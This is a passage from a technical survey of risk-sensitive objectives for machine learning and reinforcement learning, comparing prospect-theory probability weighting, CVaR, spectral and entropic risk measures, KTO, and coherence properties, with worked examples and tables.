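where $\ell$ is the loss on an example, $F(\ell)$ is its rank (the share of losses that are no larger) and $w'$ is the slope of the weighting function at that rank. The slope appears because a thin slice of examples at rank $F$ receives the share of the total weight by which $w$ rises across that slice. The slopes average 1 over all ranks, so the overall size of the loss stays roughly comparable with ordinary training.

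The 1992 curve has an infinite slope at both ends, which would put unlimited weight on single examples. Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar use a polynomial instead:

$$w(F)=\frac{3-3b}{a^2-a+1}\Big(F^3-(a+1)F^2+aF\Big)+F$$

Here $a$ is the rank at which the curve crosses the diagonal and $b$ controls how much it bends. With $a=0.5$, the slope is $3-2b$ at both ends and $b$ in the middle. The paper's main setting, $b=0.3$, gives a weight of 2.4 to the hardest and the easiest examples and 0.3 to the median one. The hardest 21% and the easiest 21% of examples gain weight, and the rest lose weight.

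They chose $b=0.3$ to stay close to the 1992 estimates for large losses. Both curves give the worst 5% of examples 11% of the weight, but the polynomial gives the worst 1% only 2.4%, compared with 4.0% under the 1992 curve. Both put much less emphasis on the worst examples than CVaR at α = 0.05, which puts all the weight on the worst 5%.

Each training step computes the losses, ranks them, looks up each weight, multiplies each example's gradient by its weight and updates the model. Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar call the update heuristic because it treats the weights as fixed while the model changes. If no two losses are equal, the gradient is exact, because a small enough step leaves the ranks unchanged. A longer step can reorder the examples, so the fixed weights no longer match the ranks. The objective is also harder to minimise than CVaR. A rank-weighted sum of convex losses is convex if the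 weights grow with the loss, but extra weight on the smallest losses destroys this convexity. Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar leave open the problem of finding an algorithm guaranteed to reach the optimum.

Three models with the same average loss show what the objective rewards:

| Losses | Average | CVaR at α = 0.10 | Human risk (a = 0.5, b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 usually, 24 in one case in ten | 15 | 24 | 16 |
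| 16 usually, 6 in one case in ten | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| 15 always | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Both objectives rank the first model last. CVaR ranks the constant 15 above the second model, while human risk ranks the second model higher because of its occasional very good result. Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar prove more generally that, for two-outcome losses with equal mean and variance, human risk is below the average when the rare outcome is good and above it when the rare outcome is bad.

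Hard examples influence training more than easy ones even when both get the same weight. Under log loss, the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the right class has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model gave that class. This is 0.01 for an example predicted at 99% and 0.9 for one predicted at 10%. Multiplying both by a weight of 2.4 gives 0.024 and 2.16, so the hard example's gradient is still 90 times larger. The extra weight on easy examples matters more with rewards, where good outcomes can be extreme, than with a loss that can't go below zero.

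Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar also offer a justification that doesn't depend on psychology. In information theory, the surprise of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability. If each loss is weighted by the average surprise of two events, a loss at most that large and a loss at least that large, the weighting function is again an inverse S. The polynomial with $b=\ln 2$, about 0.69, approximates this function and is considerably flatter than the polynomial fitted to people.

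### Reinforcement learning with CPT

In reinforcement learning the agent's total reward $R$ over an episode takes the place of the loss. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve that gives, for each level $z$, the probability of exceeding $z$. CPT bends that curve with the weighting function before measuring the area, once for gains and once for losses:

$$C(R)=\int_0^\infty w_+\big(P(u_+(R)>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^\infty w_-\big(P(u_-(R)>z)\big)\,dz$$

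Here $u_+$ is the subjective size of a gain (zero if the episode ended below the reference point) and $u_-$ is the subjective size of a loss.

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this from sampled episodes by sorting. With 100 episodes, all gains, the best one gets a weight of $w_+(0.01)$, or 5.5%. The second best gets $w_+(0.02)-w_+(0.01)$, about 2.6%, and episodes near the middle get about 0.5% each. (As printed in 2015, the formula leaves out the largest gain and hands its weight to the second largest. The difference fades with more samples, but 100 episodes of Long shot with a single 200 among them would come out at 7.3 instead of 18.6.)

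To improve the policy, the method shifts all its parameters slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, estimates the CPT value for each shift, and moves the parameters towards the better one. This works for any quantity that can be estimated, but each comparison gives only one number, the difference between the two estimates, while the policy may have thousands of parameters to adjust.

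Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a direct gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(R)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

The sum is the same as in the ordinary policy gradient, with $h_t$ standing for the history before each action. The only change is that a score φ replaces the total reward:

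$$\phi(v)=\int_0^{u_+(v)}w_+'\big(P(u_+(R')>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^{u_-(v)}w_-'\big(P(u_-(R')>z)\big)\,dz$$

$R'$ is the reward of another episode under the same policy. For an episode that ended in a gain, the first integral runs from the reference point to that gain and weights each small increment by the slope of $w_+$ at the probability of exceeding that level. The second integral does the same for losses and is subtracted. If both weighting functions are straight lines, every slope is 1 and φ is the felt value. If the utilities are also straight lines, φ is the reward itself and the formula reduces to the ordinary policy gradient.

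If a policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and we use the polynomial weighting above with no value function, φ rises by 20 between rewards of 0 and 10, by 3 between 45 and 55, and by 20 again between 90 and 100. Training therefore pushes the agent mostly to turn terrible episodes into bad ones and good episodes into excellent ones, and only weakly to improve middling ones. Under CVaR at α = 0.05, the corresponding score would be flat above a reward of 5.

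The algorithm runs one set of episodes to estimate the ranking and a separate set to compute the update. The extra work per step is a sort. It scaled better than the random-direction method on grid worlds of increasing size. As with CVaR, the best policy may depend on the running total of rewards as well as the current state.

### How many samples it takes

If the weighting function $w$ has a bounded slope, estimating the CPT value to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same rate as for a plain average. For the steeper curves fitted to people, Prashanth and colleagues show that on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{2/h}$ episodes are enough, though a particular problem may need fewer. Here $h$ is the Hölder exponent, the largest power for which the change in $w$ between any two probabilities is at most a constant times their difference raised to that power.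 The 1992 gains curve has $h = 0.61$, so making the estimate ten times as accurate multiplies the bound by about 1,900, compared with 100 for a function with a bounded slope.

Probability weighting makes estimates noisier because it puts extra weight on rare outcomes, which a sample measures worst. In Long shot, there is a 37% chance that the outcome of 200 never appears in 100 episodes, in which case the weighted estimate is 8. The estimate rises to 18.6 if the outcome appears once and 23.6 if it appears twice. The plain average in the same three cases is 8, 9.9 and 11.8. CVaR has the same difficulty in the bad tail, and CPT has it in both tails.

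The bound doesn't apply to Prelec's curve. Near zero, the curve falls more slowly than any positive power of $p$, so it has no Hölder exponent. Yet it best described people's choices in Stott's comparison.

Lepel and Barakat need even smoother weighting functions for their guarantees, and suggest trimming a small share off each end of the curve and stretching the rest to fit. This restores the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate for estimating a gradient to within an error of ε, but it changes the objective at the ends of the curve, where it is most distinctive. Cutting 1% off each end of the 1992 gains curve reduces the weight of a gain with a 1% chance from 5.5% to 3.0%, and Long shot's value from 18.6 to 13.7.

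### Why the best policy may have to be random

When the goal is to maximize average reward, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic. Randomizing between two actions gives an average reward between their separate averages, so it can't do better than the better action. Because CPT weights probabilities nonlinearly, it can value a mixture more highly than either action alone.

Lepel and Barakat prove this with a single decision. Action A pays 1 for certain, and action B pays 0 or 1.5 with equal chances. Their weighting function multiplies probabilities up to 10% by five and rises slowly after that, so a 10% chance counts as 50% and a 90% chance as 94%. An agent that always takes A gets a value of 1, and one that always takes B gets 1.08. If it takes B one time in five, it receives at least 1 with probability 0.9 and the extra half point with probability 0.1:

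$$0.94\times 1+0.50\times 0.5\approx 1.19$$

The mixture keeps most of A's safety and adds a small chance of a bonus, which the weighting inflates.

Developers often train a policy that chooses at random and then deploy it so that it always takes its most likely action. Here the deployed policy would always take A, and its value would drop to 1. The optimal policy is also optimal only for an agent that commits to it in advance. Once the random draw has picked A, the remaining prospect is worth 1, and an agent free to reconsider would switch to B or draw again.

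### What Kahneman–Tversky Optimization keeps

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, the best-known use of prospect theory in language-model training, has no probability weighting. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced this fine-tuning method in *KTO*, and it needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. They left out the weighting function because people don't see the full probability distribution of a language model's outputs. Lepel and Barakat describe the method as CPT without probability distortion.

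Each response has an implied reward $r$, the logarithm of how much more likely the model makes it than a fixed reference model does. In the compact form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, the loss on a response is

$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big) & \text{if it is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The logistic function σ, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, replaces the power function, which made training numerically unstable. The reference point $z_0$ is the average implied reward of the model's own responses, which the method estimates roughly from mismatched prompts and responses in the batch. So the "gains" and "losses" measure how far the model's probabilities have moved, not how good or harmful a response was.

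Loss aversion is optional, and the default of 1 for both λ values leaves it out. For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones, which tends in the opposite direction from human loss aversion. They suggest giving undesirable examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic text. In one experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model, they weighted undesirable responses twice as heavily as desirable ones, close to the human factor of 2.25. The model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 30.5.

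The S-shape matters. The default version scored 53.5 on grade-school math problems, against 40.0 for Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method that learns from pairs of responses. Replacing the S-shaped curve with one that is concave everywhere reduced the score to 42.5, and removing the reference point reduced it to 49.5. When a straight line replaced the curve, the score on a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, fell to 6.1.

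These results don't show that the loss works better because it resembles human psychology. With a straight line, a model can keep lowering its loss without limit by making undesirable responses ever less likely, whereas the S-shaped curve levels off. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that examples with very high or very low implied rewards have almost no effect on training, which protects the model from mislabelled data. When $\beta(r-z_0)$ reaches 4, the slope of σ is 7% of its maximum. KTO therefore gives most weight to examples near the reference point and little to the extremes, roughly the reverse of what inverse-S weighting does. Later applications, such as *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, are evidence about this loss but not about probability weighting.

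### Should a description of human choice be a training target?

The argument for using CPT as an objective is that it reflects how the people a system serves weigh outcomes and their probabilities. Prashanth and colleagues use the example of traffic signals, where the outcomes are delays and the goal is to satisfy travellers. If travellers mind a rare forty-minute delay more than its probability warrants, a controller that minimises average delay does not give them what they want. The argument is strongest when the people whose preferences are used also bear the outcomes and would stand by those preferences on reflection.

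The objection is that Tversky and Kahneman set out to describe people's choices, and a description can include mistakes. Framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same problem is worded differently, come first in their list of phenomena that a theory of choice must explain. An agent trained on CPT is also subject to framing effects, because it values outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Lepel and Barakat tested an agent with a value exponent of 0.6 and a loss factor of 2.5. It chose a certain 2 over an even chance of 5 or 0, but gambled when they reversed the signs, turning the gains into losses. They present this as a success, since people do the same and neither the average nor a standard risk-averse objective reproduced both choices. But if the reference point in the first problem were moved from 0 to 5, the certain 2 would count as a loss of 3 and the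 same agent would gamble, even though the rewards had not changed. Few designers would want behaviour to depend on where the reference point is set unless the users really have such a reference point. Lepel and Barakat warn more broadly of badly specified functions, of reinforcing undesirable biases learned from data, and of using behavioural models to manipulate people.

Prashanth and colleagues offer a second defence, that inflating small probabilities guards against errors in estimating them. In their example, one stock gains $10,000 with probability 0.001 and another gains $11 for certain. The certain gain has the higher average, but the gamble would if its true probability were 0.002. This defence is weak because weighting only moves the probability at which a small error changes the choice. With the 1992 weighting, that probability is about 0.000014 instead of 0.0011. At that point,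 the weighted objective is indifferent between $11 and a gamble with an average gain of 14 cents. Weighting therefore biases the choice towards the gamble when a gain is rare. When a loss is rare, it biases the choice towards caution, which is a better argument for weighting the bad tail than for weighting both.

There is also doubt about whether people overweight or underweight rare events. The inverse-S curve comes from experiments that told participants the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave one group of students written descriptions of six problems. A second group had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and seeing the outcomes, for as long as they liked, before choosing for real money.

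| Choice | After reading the odds | After sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of 32, over a certain 3 | 48% | 20% |
| A 2.5% chance of 32, over a 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |
| A certain loss of 3, over a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |

Those who learned from experience chose as if rare events, good or bad, deserved less weight than their probabilities. This was partly because they sampled little. The median was 15 draws per problem, and 78% of participants saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the first problem above, 18 of 25 never saw the 32. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report Fox and Hadar's view that such sampling error explains the whole gap, but argue that it is not the only cause.

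The curve fitted to described gambles may have the wrong shape for the traffic example, because commuters learn about delays by driving the same road every day. Hertwig's group describe a similar split over vaccination. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while doctors have seen hundreds of children vaccinated without harm, so parents may overweight the risk and doctors may underweight it. The designer of a system that advises on such decisions would need a reason to copy either weighting. If people ignore a rare event only because they have never experienced it, they lack information, and a designer who knows the true odds has little reason to reproduce their choice.

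## What do the two approaches share, and where do other risk-averse objectives fit?

CVaR and inverse-S weighting both sort the outcomes and average them with weights that depend only on rank. If the worst outcome in a batch becomes twice as bad, it is still the worst, so its weight stays the same. Such objectives are called distortion objectives, after the function that distorts the cumulative probabilities. Many other risk-averse objectives have this form, but two popular ones, entropic risk and variance penalties, don't.

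### One formula, many weightings

Let $Q(u)$ be the reward at rank $u$, where 0 is the worst and 1 is the best, so that $Q(0.10)$ is VaR at α = 0.10. Every distortion objective can then be written as

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,w'(u)\,du$$

The function $w$ rises from 0 to 1, and $w(u)$ is the total weight on the worst fraction $u$ of outcomes. Its slope $w'(u)$ is the weight on an outcome at that rank relative to its weight in an ordinary average. For the average, $w(u)=u$ and the slope is 1 everywhere. For CVaR, the slope is 1/α on the worst fraction α of outcomes and zero elsewhere. For inverse-S weighting, the slope is high at both ends and low in the middle. VaR is an extreme case in which $w$ jumps from 0 to 1 at α, so a single quantile gets all the weight.

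Holland and Tanabe reach the same formula from a finite dataset. They sort the losses, multiply each one by a weight that depends on its rank, and turn the sum into an integral. They note that one classical reason for weighting by rank was to discard errant values, a practice they trace to a 1912 work by Poincaré. Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar's human risk is the same formula applied to losses.

The weight on any band of outcomes is the amount by which $w$ rises across it. For the polynomial weighting with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the weight on the worst tenth is

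$$w(0.1)=2.8\,(0.001-0.015+0.05)+0.1\approx 0.20$$

This curve is symmetric, so the best tenth also gets 20%, leaving 60% for the middle eight tenths. The 1992 curve for gains runs from the best outcome to the worst, so the best tenth gets $w_+(0.1)$, or 19%, and the worst tenth gets $1-w_+(0.9)$, or 29%.

| Objective | $w(u)$ | Worst 10% | Middle 80% | Best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $u$ | 10 | 80 | 10 |
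| CVaR, α = 0.10 | $\min(u/0.1,\,1)$ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Half average, half CVaR at 0.10 | mean of the two above | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| Exponential spectrum, λ = 4 | $(1-e^{-4u})/(1-e^{-4})$ | 34 | 65 | 1 |
| Wang transform, λ = 1 | $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(u)+1)$ | 39 | 60 | 1 |
| Power distortion | $\sqrt{u}$ | 32 | 63 | 5 |
| Dual power distortion, ν = 2 | $1-(1-u)^2$ | 19 | 80 | 1 |
| Average after trimming 5% from each end | 0, then $(u-0.05)/0.9$, then 1 | 6 | 89 | 6 |
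| Polynomial, a = 0.5, b = 0.3 | inverse S | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 1992 curve, all outcomes gains | $1-w_+(1-u)$ | 29 | 53 | 19 |
| 1992 curve, all outcomes losses | $w_-(u)$ | 17 | 60 | 23 |

(Weights are percentages, and rounding keeps some rows from adding to 100.)

The Wang transform comes from insurance pricing, and Φ in its formula is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For normally distributed rewards, the transform gives the mean minus λ standard deviations. With ν = 2, the dual power distortion gives the expected reward of the worse of two independent runs. The square-root distortion has an unlimited slope at the worst outcome, so outcomes further into the tail are weighted more and more heavily relative to their probability. It gives the worst 1% of outcomes a weight of 10%, the same as CVaR at α = 0.10, but it gives the worst 0.01% a weight of 1%,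 ten times as much as CVaR does.

The trimmed average does nearly the opposite of prospect weighting. It protects against a few corrupted data points at either end of the distribution, whereas an inverse-S curve gives those points more influence. Wong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *RiskyZoo*, a software library that implements several of these objectives, describe human risk as the opposite of the trimmed average.

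The last two rows show that in cumulative prospect theory, which tail gets more weight depends on the reference point. The worst tenth of outcomes gets more weight than the best tenth when all the outcomes are gains, but less when all are losses. Even then, the 1992 curves give the most severe losses more weight than an average would.

### Between the average and CVaR

If $w'$ never increases from the worst outcome to the best, the objective is a spectral risk measure, a class that Acerbi defined in 2002. The average, CVaR and the next five rows of the table (down to the dual power distortion) belong to this class, except for the trimmed average and the prospect-theory rows. For costs instead of rewards, the direction reverses, so *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), which applies spectral measures to the costs of a language model's behaviour, requires weights that never decrease as costs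 rise.

Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions. One mixture that *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses for a trading agent puts a weight of 0.2 on CVaR at α = 0.1, 0.3 on CVaR at α = 0.6 and 0.5 on the plain average. Outcomes in the worst tenth then count three times as much as they would in a plain average, those from there up to rank 0.6 count the same, and the rest count half as much. Finer mixtures can produce any weights that decrease from the worst outcome to the best. They can't produce an inverse-S curve, because its weights rise again for the best outcomes, which would require a negative amount of some CVaR.

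The simplest mixture is a weighted sum of the average return and CVaR. An agent trained on it still learns from good episodes, and it can learn from pass/fail rewards where CVaR alone provides no gradient.

Moghimi and Ku train on spectral measures by extending the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with one threshold for each CVaR in the mixture instead of a single η. For a mixture of half average and half CVaR at α = 0.2, this gives a scoring rule that weights each point of total reward by 3 below the 0.2 quantile and by 0.5 above it. The algorithm estimates that quantile from the current policy's distribution of total rewards, trains a new policy to maximise the average score, and repeats. In theory, each round does at least as well as the last, but the process may stop short of the best policy. For CVaR alone, searching over all possible starting thresholds would find the best policy, but such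 a search is impractical with many thresholds.

They compared the mixture with its two ingredients on the trading task and on a version of the Lunar Lander simulation with wind:

| Trained on | Trading: average | Trading: CVaR at 0.2 | Lander: average | Lander: CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Half of each | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

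The trading results are as expected from the objectives, with the mixture between the other two on both measures. On the lander, the mixture had the best CVaR, and training directly on CVaR had the worst. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to blindness to success, the loss of learning signal from good episodes. Their explanation fits the failures that Greenberg and colleagues found, but the evidence here is weak because the lander scores had standard deviations of 11 to 21 points across training runs, larger than most of the differences in the table.

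*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) also lists the mean–CVaR mixture and the exponential spectrum as standard choices alongside CVaR. The exponential spectrum is easy to confuse with entropic risk, but it applies the exponential to an outcome's rank, while entropic risk applies it to the reward.

### Weights that depend on size

Entropic risk with coefficient β is

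$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]$$

A low reward makes $e^{-\beta R}$ large, so bad outcomes dominate the average inside the logarithm. The logarithm then converts the result back into units of reward. For Fragile, which pays 12 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise, β = 0.1 gives

$$-10\,\ln\big(0.95\,e^{-1.2}+0.05\,e^{2}\big)\approx 4.2$$

Steady, which always pays 10, is worth 10, and Long shot, which pays 8 with a 1% chance of 200, is worth 8.1. Steady ranks above Long shot, as it does under CVaR at α = 0.10.

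The weight on an outcome is proportional to its probability times $e^{-\beta R}$. Fragile's bad outcome gets 56% of the weight. If it were 0 instead of −20, it would still be the worst outcome, but its weight would drop to 15%. If it were −2,000, entropic risk would be about −1,970, close to the worst case, while CVaR at α = 0.10 would be −994. A single badly mismeasured reward can therefore dominate an entropic objective more than it can dominate CVaR.

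Entropic risk also depends on the units of reward. If we divide every reward by ten and keep β = 0.1, Steady is worth 1 and Fragile is worth 1.013, so Fragile now ranks above Steady even though only the units have changed. Anyone who rescales rewards during training, as is common in reinforcement learning, has to rescale β as well. The tail fraction α needs no adjustment.

In supervised learning the same objective goes by the name of tilted loss. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, define it for N examples with losses $\ell_i$ as

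$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\ell_i}\Big)$$

The tilted loss becomes the average loss as the tilt $t$ approaches zero. It approaches the largest loss when the tilt is large and positive, and the smallest when the tilt is large and negative. Positive tilts help with neglected groups and rare classes, and negative tilts suppress outliers such as mislabelled examples. The gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with each weight proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$, so every example contributes and there is no sharp cut-off like CVaR's.

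Li and colleagues prove that a positive tilt keeps the objective strongly convex when the individual losses are smooth and strongly convex. But the objective's maximum curvature grows in proportion to $t$ for large tilts, so optimisation becomes harder as the objective approaches the worst case. Their solvers took at most two to three times as long as ordinary training. Minibatches also need care, because the logarithm of a small batch's average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the full average.

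When β is small, entropic risk is close to the average minus β/2 times the variance. That suggests using the variance directly, an approach that goes back to Markowitz's work on investment portfolios. The approximation breaks down when outcomes are extreme:

| Option | Average | Variance | Average minus 0.05 × variance | Entropic risk, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
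| Fragile | 10.4 | 48.6 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Long shot | 9.92 | 365 | −8.3 | 8.1 |

A variance penalty is as large for surprise gains as for surprise losses of the same size. Long shot never returns less than 8, yet its variance-penalized score is −8.3. Removing the chance of 200 would raise that score to 8, so an agent trained this way would give up some reward to avoid that chance.

The same thing can happen to a model's losses if the objective adds the standard deviation to the average. Suppose nine examples in ten have the same loss and the tenth has a lower one. Lowering that loss by another 1 reduces the average by 0.1 but increases the standard deviation by 0.3, so training would raise the loss on the best example. Rank weights can't do this, because $w$ never falls and so no outcome gets a negative weight.

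A variance coefficient is also hard to choose, since variance is in squared units. Wong and colleagues scored five image classifiers, all about 70% accurate, by average loss plus variance. Inception had an average loss of 1.83 and a total score of 14.42, so the variance made up 87% of its score.

### Coherence

In 1999 Artzner and colleagues proposed a set of conditions that a reasonable measure of financial risk should satisfy, and called a measure that meets them coherent. Stated for rewards, with $V$ as the value that an objective gives an option, the conditions are:

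- Monotonicity: if option A pays at least as much as option B in every situation, then $V(A)\ge V(B)$.
- Shift: adding a certain amount $c$ to every outcome adds $c$ to the value.
- Scale: multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number.
- Diversification: holding half of A and half of B is worth at least the average of $V(A)$ and $V(B)$, and likewise for any other split.

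(The usual version of the fourth condition says that $V(A+B)$ is at least $V(A)+V(B)$. Given the scale condition, the two are equivalent.)

| Objective | Monotonicity | Shift | Scale | Diversification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR and other spectral measures | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Inverse-S weighting alone, one curve | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Full cumulative prospect theory | yes | no | no | no |
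| Entropic risk | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Average minus a variance penalty | no | yes | no | yes |

Any distortion objective meets the first three conditions. Shifting or rescaling the rewards doesn't change their ranks, and improving an outcome can't lower a sum whose weights are all positive or zero. A distortion objective meets the diversification condition only if $w'$ never increases from worst to best, so the coherent distortion objectives are the spectral measures.

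Combining two independent gambles makes extreme outcomes less likely, whether good or bad. Suppose each of two projects loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. Splitting a budget evenly between them reduces the chance of losing 10 to 1%, but adds an 18% chance of losing 5. CVaR at α = 0.10 improves from −10 to −5.5, and the value under polynomial inverse-S weighting improves from −2.01 to −1.74. If the projects *gain* 10 with probability 0.1 instead, the split makes the large gain less likely, and the inverse-S value falls from 2.01 to 1.74. An agent trained on the inverse-S objective would therefore split its budget when facing rare losses but concentrate it when facing rare gains.

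VaR fails for a different reason, which is that it can rate a diversified portfolio as riskier than a single loan. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of default. At α = 0.05, VaR shows no loss on either one. A portfolio with half of each has a 7.84% chance of at least one default, so VaR shows a loss even though the portfolio is safer.

Full prospect theory fails more of the conditions. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) attributes the theory's failures on shift and diversification to the nonlinear weighting, but a single weighting curve satisfies the shift condition. The shift failure comes from the curved value function or from using separate weighting curves for gains and losses, since either makes an outcome's position relative to the reference point matter. The failure on scale is milder than entropic risk's. With the 1992 value function and a reference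 point of 0, doubling every reward multiplies every option's value by 1.84, so their order doesn't change.

For model training, the first practical benefit of coherence is that it preserves convexity. If each example's loss is convex in the parameters, then halfway between two parameter settings, no example's loss exceeds the average of its losses at the two settings. Monotonicity and diversification together imply the same for the objective, so it is convex too. This argument needs both conditions, which explains why adding the standard deviation to the average can destroy convexity, a limitation Holland and Tanabe point out. That objective rewards diversification but isn't monotone. Preserving convexity helps little with neural networks, whose losses aren't convex.

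With inverse-S weighting, even simple problems lose this convexity. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures* (Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2018) addresses this for decision problems with known transition probabilities by approximating the weighting curve with a sum of seven power functions. Standard polynomial approximations worked poorly because the curve is so steep near zero. The power functions with exponents below 1 are concave and those with exponents above 1 are convex, so the objective splits into a concave part and a convex part. The algorithm replaces the part that makes the problem nonconvex with a straight-line approximation, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. Each round improves the result or leaves it unchanged, but the final policy may be only locally optimal.

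Because CVaR is coherent, it can also be read as a worst case. CVaR at α = 0.05 is the lowest average reward possible when any outcome can become up to 20 times more likely, with others becoming less likely to compensate. A low CVaR therefore means that the average reward could be low if conditions got worse. The value under inverse-S weighting can be higher than the plain average, so it isn't the worst case over any such set of changes.

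### Decisions over time

Of the objectives in the table of weights, only the plain average has a simple Bellman equation for total reward. The remedy used for CVaR, adding the reward so far to the state, works for all the others. Lepel and Barakat prove this for any objective that depends only on the distribution of total reward, if rewards are deterministic given the state and action and the agent also knows the time.

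Under entropic risk, unlike other risk-averse objectives, the best action doesn't depend on the reward so far. Since $e^{-\beta(x+y)}$ equals $e^{-\beta x}$ times $e^{-\beta y}$, the reward so far ($x$) multiplies the term for every possible future reward ($y$) by the same factor. Lepel and Barakat cite a result by Bäuerle and Rieder that, among continuous and increasing utility functions, only straight lines and exponentials have this property. They also show that adding probability weighting can remove it, even with an exponential value function.

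An agent that applies the same risk measure to the remaining reward at every step can optimise something other than its original objective. Moghimi and Ku show this with an example in which the objective includes CVaR at α = 0.4 and the first step leads to one of two states. Half of the possible futures from the first state belong to the worst 40% overall, compared with a quarter of those from the second. To stay consistent with the original objective, the agent should therefore look at the worst 50% of futures in the first state and the worst 25% in the second, rather than the worst 40% in both. On the trading task, an agent that applied CVaR at α = 0.5 afresh at each step reached a CVaR of 0.14, while two that optimised the CVaR of the total reward reached 0.27 and 0.28.

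Prospect theory also has a nested version, which applies the distortion at each step and has a Bellman equation. Prashanth and Fu trace it to a doctoral dissertation by Lin, and Cubuktepe and Topcu use it in their method. Like nested CVaR, it is a different objective from the version applied to total reward.

The best policy may have to be random under inverse-S weighting, but it never has to be under a spectral measure if the agent tracks its reward so far. For any fixed set of thresholds, a spectral measure becomes an ordinary average of a score, so randomising can't beat the best deterministic policy. This holds for every set of thresholds, including the best one.

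### What only prospect theory has

Prospect theory's reference point and curved value function don't fit into the quantile formula. Cubuktepe and Topcu call prospect theory a generalisation of VaR and CVaR, and suitable choices of its functions do reproduce them, but those choices remove everything that makes it a model of human behaviour. Lepel and Barakat show that prospect theory reduces to a distortion objective when the value function is a straight line and the gain and loss weighting curves come from a single curve. The 1992 weighting curves don't come from a single curve, which is why Fragile's decision weights added up to 90% instead of 100%.

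Contrary to what Lepel and Barakat argue, a distortion objective can combine extreme pessimism about rare losses with mild optimism about rare gains, because the two ends of $w$ can be set separately. For example, a curve could give the worst 1% of outcomes a weight of 20% and the best 1% a weight of 2%. But a distortion objective can't change the weight on the worst 1% according to whether those outcomes are gains or losses, because that requires a reference point.

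Putting extra weight on the good tail requires only a $w'$ that rises again at the top, not a reference point or a value function. No spectral measure can give an option a value above its average, so none can rank Long shot, which averages 9.92, above Steady. But the polynomial inverse-S weighting gives Long shot a value of 12.5.

A designer can keep only the half of this weighting that covers the worse outcomes. The designer keeps the polynomial's slope from the worst outcome, where it is 2.4, to the median, where it is 0.3, then holds it at 0.3 up to the best outcome and rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The result is a spectral measure that puts 31% of the weight on the worst tenth of outcomes, 64% on the middle 80% and 5% on the best tenth. Moghimi and Ku's mixture of half average and half CVaR at α = 0.2 has nearly the same weights, at 30%, 65% and 5%.

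## Can giving extra weight to rare large gains do harm?

Long shot pays 8 with probability 0.99 and 200 otherwise. Prospect weighting counts the 1% chance of 200 as 5.5%, so it ranks Long shot above options with higher averages. Rarer gains get even larger multipliers. Near zero, the 1992 curve for gains is roughly proportional to $p^{0.61}$, so the multiplier (the weight divided by the probability) is roughly proportional to $p^{-0.39}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

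| Chance of the top gain | Decision weight | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 5.5% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 14 |
| 0.0001% | 0.022% | 220 |

The best outcome in a training batch always falls in the steep part of the curve. The best of 64 episodes counts 4.5 times as much as in a plain average, and the best of 1,000 counts 14 times as much. With Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar's polynomial weighting, the multiplier never exceeds 2.4, whatever the batch size.

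### Gambles with infinite value

In the St. Petersburg gamble, the player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and wins $2^n$ dollars if that takes $n$ tosses. Each possible prize adds $2^{-n}\times 2^n$, or one dollar, to the average, so the average is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024) remark in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that few people would pay more than $20 to play.

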